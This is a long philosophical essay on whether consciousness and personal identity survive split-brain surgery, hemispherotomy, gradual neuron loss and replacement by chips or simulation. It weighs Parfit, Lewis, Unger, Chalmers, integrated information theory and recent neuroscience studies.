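The original subject can't be identical to both subjects after surgery, because those two are different subjects, and one may see "key" while the other sees "ring". Schechter can say that the original person survives, since on her view there is only one person before and after, but that leaves open what happened to the original subject. Dainton and Bayne's account doesn't answer this either, because their thesis covers only streams that do not branch.

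David Lewis argued in 1976 that both people who result from a division can survive it without contradiction. He held that a person is a series of stages over time, and that two people can share some of their stages, as two bus routes can share a street before they separate. On this view, two people were present before the division, sharing every thought and sensation, and they separated afterwards. If this applies to subjects of experience, callosotomy neither ends a consciousness nor creates one.

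Lewis's view makes the number of subjects depend on the future. Suppose a woman has a toothache on the morning of her operation. Two subjects shared the pain if the surgeon goes ahead, but only one felt it if the surgeon cancels, even though her brain that morning was exactly the same in either case. Lewis can reply that we should count the two as one while they share everything, which makes the result less shocking but doesn't remove it.

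Shared stages also raise a problem about desires. If the woman hopes that morning to live for many years, both subjects have that hope in a single thought. If one hemisphere then dies a week after the operation, the hope can come true for only one of them.

Parfit thought the question of which person he would be is empty, like his question about the club that starts meeting again. He thought "neither" was the best description, but that division would not be as bad as death, because his relation to each survivor would contain what matters in ordinary survival. *Split Brains* notes that Parfit, like Nagel, denied that split-brain patients have any countable number of minds.

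Another of his examples makes it harder to believe that division ends a subject. He imagines that he can divide his mind at will. During a physics exam he does so, works on a problem in two ways at once, one with each hand, and reunites his mind a few minutes later. Afterwards he remembers doing both calculations and being unaware of each while doing the other. If every division ended a subject, he would have ceased to exist halfway through the exam, and it would be unclear who finished it.

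Nobody has reversed a complete callosotomy, so no one can report what both halves were like. But someone about to have the operation would surely want to avoid severe pain in either hemisphere afterwards, including pain in the right hemisphere she might never be able to mention.

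## Losing or disconnecting half of the brain

After a callosotomy, both hemispheres still receive signals from the body and can still control movement. In some severe childhood epilepsies, however, one hemisphere causes so many seizures that surgeons remove it (hemispherectomy) or disconnect it (hemispherotomy). In a hemispherotomy, they cut its connections to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave most of it in the skull with its blood supply.

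*‘To improve is to change’—but is it safe?* dates the first report of a hemispherectomy for seizures to 1938 and notes that most surgeons now prefer to disconnect the hemisphere. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) say that disconnection causes fewer complications than removal.

Hemispherectomy and hemispherotomy have much the same effect on the hemisphere that stays connected to the body, because both operations stop it from receiving signals from the other side. But a hemispherectomy leaves nothing on the other side that could be conscious, while a hemispherotomy leaves living cortex there that can neither sense nor act.

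### Living with one hemisphere

Patients remain conscious after either operation, and those who can speak can report what they experience. *Determinants of functional outcome after pediatric hemispherotomy* gives results for 455 children from five epilepsy centres. An average of five years after surgery, 75% had no seizures, 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak. Only 8% could grasp with the hand that the disconnected hemisphere used to control.

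In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) list IQ scores for 22 people who had had a hemispherotomy. The scores ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, compared with an average of 100 in the general population. The highest score was that of a woman who was ten when surgeons disconnected her right hemisphere. Years of epilepsy and brain damage had probably lowered many of these people's IQs before the surgery.

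Surgical removal of a hemisphere provides the strongest evidence that a very large loss need not end a consciousness. But most of the patients are children whose removed hemisphere was already diseased, often from birth, so the healthy hemisphere may have taken over much of the work before the operation. In that case, the surgeon removed far less than half of what was supporting the child's consciousness. A healthy adult who suddenly lost a hemisphere might do much worse.

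Some cases make this less of a worry. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a boy who developed Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that destroys one hemisphere, at 13. Surgeons disconnected his right hemisphere less than a year later, so it had presumably developed normally for most of his life. Three years after the operation, he attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

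According to *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*, 64% of 44 patients with this disease had stable cognitive abilities after surgery. Surgeons also operate on adults, and researchers quoted in NeurologyLive's *Hemispherectomy similarly safe and effective in adults and children with epilepsy* think this can be safe, although patients are likely to move better afterwards if they have the operation early in life. Patients also stay conscious during the Wada test, which leaves the brain no time to reorganise.

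So neither hemisphere seems to be critical to having some consciousness, as long as the other one works. On most accounts of survival, the patient is also the same subject as before. Enough of the original brain remains to satisfy McMahan's account. The remaining hemisphere passes Duncan's test, since it was there all along and can be conscious by itself. Patients who keep their memories and character satisfy the psychological account. Only someone who thinks that subjects never last more than a moment has to disagree, and on that view the same subject wouldn't persist even without surgery.

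### Islands of awareness

It is much harder to find out whether the disconnected hemisphere experiences anything. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) defines an "island of awareness" as a stream of consciousness that no signal from the body or the outside world can shape and that cannot affect any movement.

Some people become almost as isolated as a disconnected hemisphere and later describe the experience. In severe cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, patients become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation. Doctors can mistake the condition for brain death, yet some patients later recall being vividly conscious. People can also still have experiences while dreams or the anaesthetic ketamine cut them off from the world. A disconnected hemisphere, however, never regains contact with the world as all these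 people do.

Bayne and colleagues also consider whole brains kept alive outside the body. In one experiment, researchers restored circulation and some cell functions in pigs' brains up to four hours after death. They saw no brain-wide activity, but the fluid they used contained a drug that suppresses it.

An isolated hemisphere is a more promising candidate for consciousness in one respect, since it was once part of a conscious person's brain. The similar hemisphere on the other side of the skull still supports consciousness. However, the isolated hemisphere no longer receives input from the brainstem and thalamus. If these structures only excite the cortex, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace their input and make the hemisphere conscious. If they are part of the physical basis of experience, no isolated hemisphere could be conscious, however active it was.

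### Brain networks that survive disconnection

The first studies used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity. Activity in regions that work together tends to rise and fall at the same time, even when a person is lying still. Researchers call these groups of regions networks.

Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgery, including the one with Rasmussen's encephalitis. Activity in each boy's two hemispheres was almost uncorrelated, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.03, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 in healthy children of similar ages. Blood flow in the disconnected hemispheres was also low, but all six networks the researchers looked for were still present, each confined to its own side.

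The researchers then used a computer program trained on data from 45 adults with severe brain injuries to tell minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. They ran it only on the older boy, and it gave his isolated hemisphere a 65% probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients. His other hemisphere got 96%, though he was attending high school. The program had no category for a fully conscious person, so these figures are weak evidence of how conscious either hemisphere was. Blauwblomme and colleagues treat them as only indicative.

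Bauer and colleagues scanned a larger group and focused on the default-mode network, which is more active when people daydream, remember or think ahead. They could analyse 26 connected hemispheres but only eight isolated ones, because old damage covered too much of the network in the rest. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in regions at the front and back of the network still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people. But these hemispheres had weaker negative connectivity, which is the tendency of certain other regions to become less active when this network becomes more active.

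Two of the patients were also scanned before surgery. Each had one network that spanned both hemispheres before the operation and two separate networks, one on each side, afterward. In one patient, the link to the front of the network was missing from the isolated side five months after the operation.

These networks lie close to the brain's midline, and processing the scans blurs neighbouring signals together, so some activity from the connected side might have leaked into the results. Probably little did, since the researchers found no significant correlation between the network in the isolated hemisphere and activity on the other side. Blood vessels could also have caused errors. In the younger boy, an apparent link between the isolated cortex and the cerebellum disappeared when Blauwblomme's group removed the signal from a large vein.

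Bauer and colleagues conclude that the isolated hemisphere meets a necessary but not sufficient condition for consciousness. The condition may not even be necessary. Colombo and colleagues point out that people can have vivid experiences while psychedelic drugs disrupt the default-mode network, and that the network can persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. The scans therefore rule out silence or random activity in the isolated hemisphere, but they are as consistent with dreamless sleep as with awareness.

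### Sleep-like waves in awake children

Colombo and colleagues studied electrical activity instead, using scalp electrode recordings of ten awake children made before surgery and again 7 to 35 months afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the rear part of one in the other three. The researchers excluded any stretch of recording with epileptic discharges and analysed the remaining background activity.

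Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how a signal's power is spread over slow and fast waves. Brain signals usually get weaker as frequency rises, and on a graph with logarithmic scales the decline is close to a straight line. The exponent is the slope of that line. With an exponent of −1, waves at ten cycles a second have a tenth of the power of waves at one cycle a second, and with an exponent of −2 they have a hundredth. A lower exponent therefore means slow waves dominate more. Because the measure compares parts of the same signal, it is less sensitive to how much cortex the child has left.

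The exponent fell in the disconnected cortex of all ten children and did not change significantly on the other side. To interpret the values, the researchers compared them with recordings from 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime clinic visit.

| Cortex | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected side | Between waking and N1, the lightest sleep | Between N2 and N3 |
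| Other side | Closest to waking | Closest to waking |

A child could thus be watching a cartoon with one hemisphere while the other produced the slow waves of deep sleep. The likely cause is the loss of input from the thalamus and brainstem, because both hemispheres had lost their connections to each other, but only the one that had also lost this input produced slow waves.

The waves were smaller and longer than those of healthy sleepers, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates. Anil Seth, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that this state can't really count as sleep, which is "very carefully orchestrated".

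A study from China, *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026), describes what happened in the stretches that Colombo's group left out. It followed 16 children for two years. Three to four months after surgery, epileptic discharges in the disconnected hemisphere had increased in 11 of them. Nine showed bursts of large waves separated by one to three seconds of near silence. A similar pattern occurs in very deep anaesthesia, although in these children the bursts contained epileptic spikes. By two years, the main background activity was slow waves in 11 children and very weak activity in the other five.

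### How much the waves count against awareness

During sleep, slow waves accompany a breakdown in communication between cortical neurons, so finding them in the isolated hemisphere is evidence that it experiences nothing. This outweighs the evidence from the scans, because the networks would look much the same whether or not the hemisphere was conscious.

But people woken from N2 and N3 sleep quite often say they were experiencing something. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have very large slow waves while awake and conscious. Marcello Massimini, who led the study, told Scientific American that using slow waves as a proxy for unconsciousness is "not watertight".

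The type of wave may matter. Large, steep, widespread waves tend to precede reports of dreams, perhaps because they reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, while small, shallow, local ones tend to precede reports of no experience. Colombo and colleagues think the waves in the isolated cortex resemble the second type, which would make awareness less likely still. They recorded from only 19 electrodes on each child's scalp, too few to be sure of this. Electrodes inside the skull might also reveal small areas of waking activity that the scalp recordings missed.

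The children's brains were unhealthy before surgery. The diseased side already showed some slowing, and 12 of the 16 children in Cui's group had slow waves there. This can't explain the further drop that Colombo's group found after the operation, but a healthy hemisphere cut off in the same way might behave somewhat differently.

### What a direct test would add

Both the Colombo and Bauer groups suggest measuring the perturbational complexity index in isolated hemispheres. The test doesn't require working senses or a response from the patient. It would also help show whether one part of the isolated cortex can still affect other parts in varied ways, which the other studies leave open. A complex response to the test's magnetic pulse would be strong evidence of awareness despite the slow waves, and a simple one would considerably strengthen the case against it. The main practical obstacle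 is that the pulse could trigger seizures in tissue prone to them.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, doubt that anyone could interpret the score. A temperature of 40°C means illness in a human but is normal for a bird. Similarly, a cutoff that separates conscious from unconscious people might mean something else in an isolated hemisphere, and nobody can recalibrate it there without reports of experience.

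In a reply published alongside Cecconi and colleagues' letter, Bayne, Seth and Massimini noted that anyone who thinks animals are conscious already relies on signs that researchers first checked in humans. That is a fair answer, but hemispherotomy patients offer a better one. Each patient's connected hemisphere has also lost its partner and is known to be conscious. If the isolated hemisphere gave nearly as complex a response as the connected one, it would be hard to dismiss the result as a calibration problem.

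In a few patients, surgeons leave the pathway for smell connected to the isolated cortex. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether this cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. A difference would show that the cortex still processes information about the world, though a brain can do that unconsciously.

The three children with only a rear disconnection would be especially interesting to test, because their isolated cortex includes much of the region that proponents of integrated information theory favour, but no prefrontal cortex. According to global workspace theory, consciousness requires something that performs the functions of both frontal and parietal circuits, so this tissue would experience nothing even if someone managed to wake it. Under integrated information theory, it might experience something. At present, the tissue is probably unconscious under either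 theory, because all three children showed the same slowing as the others.

### Whose experience it would be

If an isolated hemisphere had experiences, they might resemble a dream, as the neurologist Theodor Rüber imagines. Bayne and colleagues ask whether these experiences would belong to a separate subject or to the patient, who would then have two streams of consciousness but know about only one.

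A patient with an isolated hemisphere is harder to count as a single subject than one who has had a callosotomy. Schechter's reason for counting a split-brain patient as one person doesn't apply, because an isolated hemisphere performs no actions that the speaking hemisphere could accept as its own. The patient could not remember or act on any experiences it had, and could learn of them only from a scientist. Apart from their shared history and blood supply, the two streams of consciousness would be as separate as those of two people.

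Even with that history, it is unclear what happened to the original subject. If both hemispheres are conscious afterwards, the operation has divided the subject, which raises the same puzzle as a callosotomy.

On McMahan's account, isolating a hemisphere may end the original subject even if that hemisphere is asleep. Like the hemispheres of his coma patient, it might produce a mind again if someone restored its input. If it keeps that capacity, the brain now has two successors, one awake and one asleep, and his rule against division implies that the original subject does not survive. As with a callosotomy, his account then implies that destroying the hemisphere instead of isolating it would have saved the patient.

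McMahan could reply that a badly diseased hemisphere no longer has enough capacity to count. That may be true of many patients, but is less convincing for a boy whose hemisphere had been healthy until a few months before. The reply would also make his survival depend on the condition of tissue he can no longer feel or use.

If the isolated hemisphere is a subject, its interests could also conflict with the patient's. It might be in distress for years without being able to show it, and removing it would end both the distress and the subject. The recordings make this unlikely, which is some reassurance to surgeons who leave it in place.

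## Losing or replacing parts a little at a time

Alzheimer's disease destroys a brain over years, unlike surgery that disconnects a hemisphere in a single operation. The death of any one of the brain's billions of neurons seems to make no difference to whether the patient is conscious. If no single neuron's death ever makes a difference, it is hard to see when gradual loss could end a consciousness.

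### When gradual loss ends a consciousness

The puzzle resembles an ancient one about taking grains away from a heap of sand:

1. A person with all 86 billion neurons is conscious.
2. Nobody stops being conscious by losing a single neuron.
3. So someone who had lost every neuron, one after another, would still be conscious.

The conclusion is absurd, so step 2 can't be right as it stands. Perhaps there is a sharp threshold at which losing one more neuron ends the patient's experience. That neuron need not have had a special function. If the disease had killed the neurons in another order, the loss of a different one would have ended experience. Integrated information theory allows for something like this, because under its exclusion rule a tiny change can break one large complex into several small ones.

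The boundary might instead be vague. As a man loses his hair one strand at a time, there may be stages at which it is neither true nor false that he is bald. Vagueness is harder to accept for experience, because even a faint pain is a pain, and it seems that a patient must either feel something or feel nothing. But our difficulty in imagining a borderline case is only weak evidence against it, because whenever we imagine an experience from the inside, we imagine a definite one.

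Consciousness could also be a matter of degree. A patient's experience can become poorer, with fewer colours, thoughts and feelings, but this doesn't tell us when it ends completely. Proponents of integrated information theory would say that the exact moment hardly matters. Tononi and Boly compare the tiny complexes left in a disintegrated brain to a temperature of −270°C, which is above absolute zero but not meaningfully warm.

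Their own measure makes step 2 more doubtful. They say that Φ, the amount of structure in an experience, can grow double-exponentially with the number of units in the complex. Four units can form 15 groups, which can combine in 32,767 ways, while three units can form only seven groups, which can combine in 127 ways. In a brain, losing one neuron could therefore reduce Φ by an astronomical factor, even though the patient would notice nothing. This supports the view of Barrett and colleagues that a higher Φ doesn't simply mean more consciousness.

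Progressive dementia raises the question in practice. In the last stage of Alzheimer's disease, patients may no longer speak, recognise their family or respond to a voice. Tononi and Boly say doctors would need a tested theory to judge whether a patient with terminal dementia is conscious. Carers sometimes report that a patient who had not communicated for a long time suddenly talked sensibly again, often shortly before death. If these reports are accurate, abilities that seemed lost were still there.

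Brain measurements can't locate the boundary either. Researchers chose the perturbational complexity index's cutoff of 0.31 to fit a group of people, so a patient whose score falls from 0.32 to 0.30 has not necessarily crossed any boundary.

A brain with no working neurons has too little left to sustain a consciousness, however vague the boundary between enough and too little is. If a consciousness ends when too little of the brain is left, then the claim that removing critical parts ends it still holds when those parts are lost gradually, even if there is no exact moment at which it ends.

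### Parfit's spectrum

Gradual replacement is a harder test, because the brain keeps working throughout. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a range of operations that he called the physical spectrum. In each one, surgeons destroy some proportion of his cells and replace them, all at once, with exact duplicates. At one end they replace 1%, and at the other they destroy his whole brain and body and build a replica out of new matter. In every case, whoever wakes up has exactly his memories and character.

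If keeping his memories and character is enough for survival, Parfit survives every operation. Someone who thinks Parfit needs his own brain to survive will say that he survives 1% replacement but not 100%. There must then be a critical percentage somewhere in between, or a range where the question has no answer. Parfit found a critical percentage very hard to believe in. Nothing could explain why it was 47% and not 48%, and nobody could discover it, because the person who woke up would say the same things on either side of it. He concluded that in the middle of the range, whether he would survive is an empty question.

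Vagueness about identity is easier to accept than vagueness about experience. In every case in Parfit's spectrum, the person who wakes up is fully conscious, and the only uncertainty is whose consciousness it is.

### Unger on slow replacement

Each case in the spectrum is a single operation, but surgeons could also perform many small ones in a row. Parfit compared two ways of replacing a diseased brain with a healthy duplicate. Surgeons could perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or they could remove the whole brain and then insert all hundred new parts. On Peter Unger's account, Parfit could survive the hundred operations but not the single one.

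Unger's reason is that new parts need time to assimilate. Suppose the surgeons replace one part a month. Each new part joins 99 others that are already producing the patient's core psychology, or basic mental capacities, and helps produce it for a month before the surgeons replace the next part. After eight years and four months, none of the original brain is left, but each replacement left most of the parts producing the patient's mind still working. If the surgeons replaced all hundred parts within ten seconds, the steps would be just as small, but no part would have time to assimilate.

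Parfit thought that a temporary connection to some of the old parts was too small a difference to determine whether someone lives or dies. The same objection arises when a surgeon replaces neurons under anaesthetic. Unger's emphasis on time partly answers it, because parts that work together for a month are more substantially connected than parts that do so for a fraction of a second. But it isn't obvious why a perfect duplicate would need that time. A transplanted part that fits badly may need to form new connections, but one that arrives with all the right connections works fully from the first second. Unger's supporters therefore have to say that whether a part belongs to a mind depends on its history as well as on how it works.

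The brain constantly replaces its atoms, and hardly anyone thinks that this kills people. But most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, so people are known to survive only the renewal of material inside their cells. This leaves open whether they would survive the slow replacement of the cells themselves.

### Chalmers on fading experience

Silicon chips raise an additional doubt, because they might not produce experience at all. Chalmers argues that they would in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He defends the principle that any two systems with the same functional organisation, described in enough detail, have exactly similar experiences. A description of functional organisation lists a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs, but not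 what the components are made of.

His first argument concerns fading qualia:

1. Suppose that a robot with chips in place of neurons has the same functional organisation as Chalmers but no experience.
2. A series of systems connects Chalmers to the robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and all have the same organisation, so they all behave alike.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade.
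4. It does not vanish at a single step. If it did, swapping one neuron for a chip and back could switch a whole field of experience off and on.
5. If it fades, a system halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid.
6. A rational, conscious being whose thinking works normally is not so badly wrong about its own experience.
7. So experience neither vanishes nor fades, and the robot is conscious after all.

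Chalmers imagines Joe at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge.

Unlike the heap puzzle, which it resembles, the argument doesn't assume that small changes never add up. Chalmers accepts that there could be a continuous series of cases, but in step 6 he gives a separate reason to think the middle cases can't occur. He claims only to show that fading is very implausible in the actual world, and admits that it involves no contradiction.

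Step 4 is weaker than it looks. Chalmers says the known fundamental laws relate quantities continuously, and that combining continuous laws can't produce a jump. But when two quantities change smoothly, one can overtake the other at a single point. Integrated information theory depends on comparing quantities in this way, so its proponents already accept that a tiny change can alter who is conscious. Chalmers could reply that a law making consciousness depend on a comparison is the sort of oddity he had in mind.

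### The switch in the brain

Chalmers's second argument, about dancing qualia, is meant to show that the robot's experiences would also be of the same kind as his:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of Chalmers sees blue where he sees red.
2. Imagine replacing his brain with chips a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so at least one of these steps makes a difference big enough to notice.
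3. A surgeon installs the chip version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them.
4. Each time the surgeon flips the switch, the apple on Chalmers's desk changes colour for him.
5. His functional organisation stays the same, so he never notices the change, however closely he looks.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change.
7. So the duplicate sees red too.

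He adds that if people's experiences could change in this way without their noticing, it might be happening all the time, since the molecules in their neurons are always changing.

Chalmers limits the swap to a tenth of the brain because, he concedes, replacing half at once might create a new person, and it would be no surprise if a new person noticed no change. He therefore assumes that the same subject is there before and after each flip. At most, his argument shows that the chips produce the same kind of experience, which a robot built from scratch to the same design would also have, though nobody would think the robot was Chalmers.

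### The premise that opponents reject

Both arguments depend on the claim that a person's experience could not change greatly while their judgments about it stayed the same. John Searle suggested, against this, that as the chips spread you might realise with horror that you were going blind, while hearing your own voice say that you see a red object. Chalmers answers that no part of the brain could be having this thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips were having it.

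Others accept that Joe would be wrong without knowing it. Blind people with Anton's syndrome insist that they can see, so errors this large do happen. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. This is true if unimpaired reasoning just means reasoning that functions normally. But anyone who doubts that chips can be conscious already thinks that the robot at the end of the series would sincerely and wrongly say it was conscious, even though its reasoning functioned normally. Joe's reports come from an identical process, so it isn't clear why having a little experience left would make them more trustworthy.

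In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen avoids Joe's predicament by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the brain activity behind it works as a whole, not as a sum of separate contributions. Replacing neurons might then leave experience vivid until the system reached a range where there was no fact about whether it was conscious at all. No system in the series would definitely have dull experiences that it judged to be vivid. The reply is promising for people who can accept borderline consciousness, but it won't help those who think experience must be either present or absent.

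Proponents of integrated information theory have to reject Chalmers's claim about judgment, because they hold that a system can lose its experience while keeping its functions. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, argue that rejecting it undermines the theory's starting point, which is each person's certainty of being conscious. If people's judgments about their experience can be as wrong as Joe's, they might be equally wrong when they judge that they are conscious, so they could not be certain of it.

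Proponents could answer that the certainty comes from having the experience, not from the judgment. Conscious people would then have something that an unconscious duplicate lacks, but the duplicate would give the same answer in the same words.

### Chips that copy the wiring and computers that don't

The theory's implications for replacement depend on the parts used. If each chip takes over one neuron's connections, the brain's causal structure may survive. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports that Tononi and Koch think an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious. But imitating neurons would not be enough, because under the theory a large component made of smaller ones counts as a unit only if it is properly integrated itself, and a chip with a miniature computer inside might not be.

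Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, therefore uses a different procedure to challenge the theory. Tiny devices in the brain send each neuron's input to an outside computer, which calculates the neuron's response and sends it back. Once the computer simulates two connected neurons, it also simulates the connection between them. By the end, software has replaced all the physical feedback loops in the brain. The person's behaviour never changes, but according to the theory they are no longer conscious.

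Shanahan imagines doing this to Tononi without telling him. The simulated Tononi still defends the theory and insists he is conscious. Suppose someone tortures him, erases the memory, and switches the original neurons back on. If the theory is correct, nobody felt the torture. Shanahan doubts that even the poorest and most committed supporter would agree to this for $10,000.

He is probably right, but a refusal would show very little, because even someone who was 95% sure of the theory would have good reason to turn down a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is stronger. Nobody learns that they are conscious by measuring the integrated information in their brain, and the events that lead the real Tononi to say "I am conscious" have exact counterparts in the simulation.

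Tononi and Boly would deny that the causes are alike. They hold that only what exists for itself can cause anything, so a conscious person's experience causes their words, while a computer has no experience that could cause its words. The two cases therefore differ under their theory, but this difference gives the speaker no way to tell which case they are in.

### A computer that simulates four units

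Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked out an example in full to show how function and experience could come apart. Their target system has four on-off units, called P, Q, R and S, whose next states depend on their present ones. They compared it with a very simple computer that simulates it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works:

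1. Four data registers hold the present states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold a table that gives the next state of the target for each of its 16 possible states.
3. A selecting circuit uses the present state to find the right entry in the table.
4. A clock lets the data registers take on the new state, and the cycle begins again.

The computer has 117 units and needs eight updates for each step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states indefinitely. The researchers then applied the theory's calculations to both systems.

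| | Target system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Does the whole form one complex? | Yes | No, φs is zero |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each complex |
| Effect of switching to a different target | The structure changes substantially | The structures stay simple and much the same |

The computer breaks up into small complexes because its activity passes through bottlenecks and most of its components affect only a few others. Grouping the components into larger units doesn't help, because the groups that qualify as units under the theory don't match the parts of the system being simulated. The researchers also argue that a computer of this design could be large enough to simulate anything, including a human brain, and would still break up in this way.

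The theory implies, by this same argument, that language models running on ordinary computers aren't conscious, however well they talk. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether computers built more like brains, or quantum computers, could be conscious.

All of this follows from the definitions of integrated information theory and is not evidence that the theory is true. But if surviving requires being conscious, the theory implies that no one would survive as a program on an ordinary computer.

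### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on what the parts of a system do for one another. Some could accept the verdict on this computer because it finds each new state by looking it up in a table, and many functionalists deny that a table of someone's responses has the organisation of that person's mind. They could insist on a program that computes what each unit does from its inputs. Proponents of integrated information theory would answer that this program would still run on the same processor, with the same bottlenecks.

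The bottlenecks would not change Chalmers's view. He extends his series of replacements until a single worker does the job of every neuron in turn and keeps written records of their states. He thinks that if the records cause one another to change in the right way, the system as a whole has the original experiences, though the worker does not. A processor updating its memory does much the same thing as the worker. Many people find it incredible that such a system could be conscious, and Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons is.

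Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. Functionalists can answer with a simulated calculator, which really adds. Neither comparison advances the argument, because choosing one means already assuming that consciousness is like mass (the star) or like arithmetic (the calculator).

In 2019, Doerig, Herzog and two colleagues published a more serious challenge, the "unfolding argument". Networks with feedback loops have φs, and networks whose signals run in only one direction have none, but a one-way network can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, which would be the same in both cases. Doerig and his colleagues conclude that theories based on causal structure are either false or untestable.

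Tononi and Boly reply that this begs the question by defining consciousness in terms of behaviour. That isn't quite fair, since the argument need only assume that behaviour is the evidence for consciousness. Their better reply is the general one that theorists can first test the theory in people, whose brains all have feedback loops. Applying the theory to computers would still be a leap, because no report from a computer could confirm or refute the result.

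### Verdicts on loss, replacement and copying

Replacement matters most to the removal claim when an account allows every original part to be replaced. On such an account, no original part is permanently critical, because something else can take over its work. The table applies each account to one person's brain. "Chips" means a gradual replacement that leaves behaviour unchanged. In the last column, someone destroys the brain and later puts an exact copy in the same body.

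| Account | Gradual loss of neurons | Gradual replacement by living neurons | Gradual replacement by chips | Destruction, then an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Experience shrinks or breaks up until only tiny complexes remain | Consciousness continues if the causal structure does; no rule for whether the subject is the same | As for living neurons if the chips keep that structure; consciousness ends if an ordinary computer takes over | The copy is conscious; no rule for whether the subject is the same |
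| Continuity of experience (Dainton and Bayne) | The subject lasts until the capacity for experience goes | Survives | Survives if the chips carry on the stream or the capacity for it | Ends |
| Embodied mind account (McMahan) | The subject lasts until too little working brain is left for consciousness | Survives if the replacement is slow | Unclear, since it may no longer be the same brain | Ends |
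| Unger's account of 1990 | The subject lasts until core psychology goes | Survives if new parts have time to assimilate | Survives on the same condition, if chips can produce core psychology | Ends |
| Animalism | Survives while the organism lives, even without experience | Survives | Survives while the organism lives | Survives if the body stays alive throughout |
| Psychological continuity | Ends when too little memory and character carries over | Survives | Survives if chips can carry mental states | Survives only if copying is the right kind of link |
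| Global workspace theory | Consciousness lasts until no broadcast is possible; no verdict on the subject | Consciousness continues; no verdict on the subject | Consciousness continues if the chips keep up the broadcast; no verdict on the subject | The copy is conscious; no verdict on the subject |
| Separate moments, with no lasting subject | The series of experiences stops when the brain can't produce another | The series continues | The series continues if chips produce experience | A new series begins, unless copying is the right kind of causal link |
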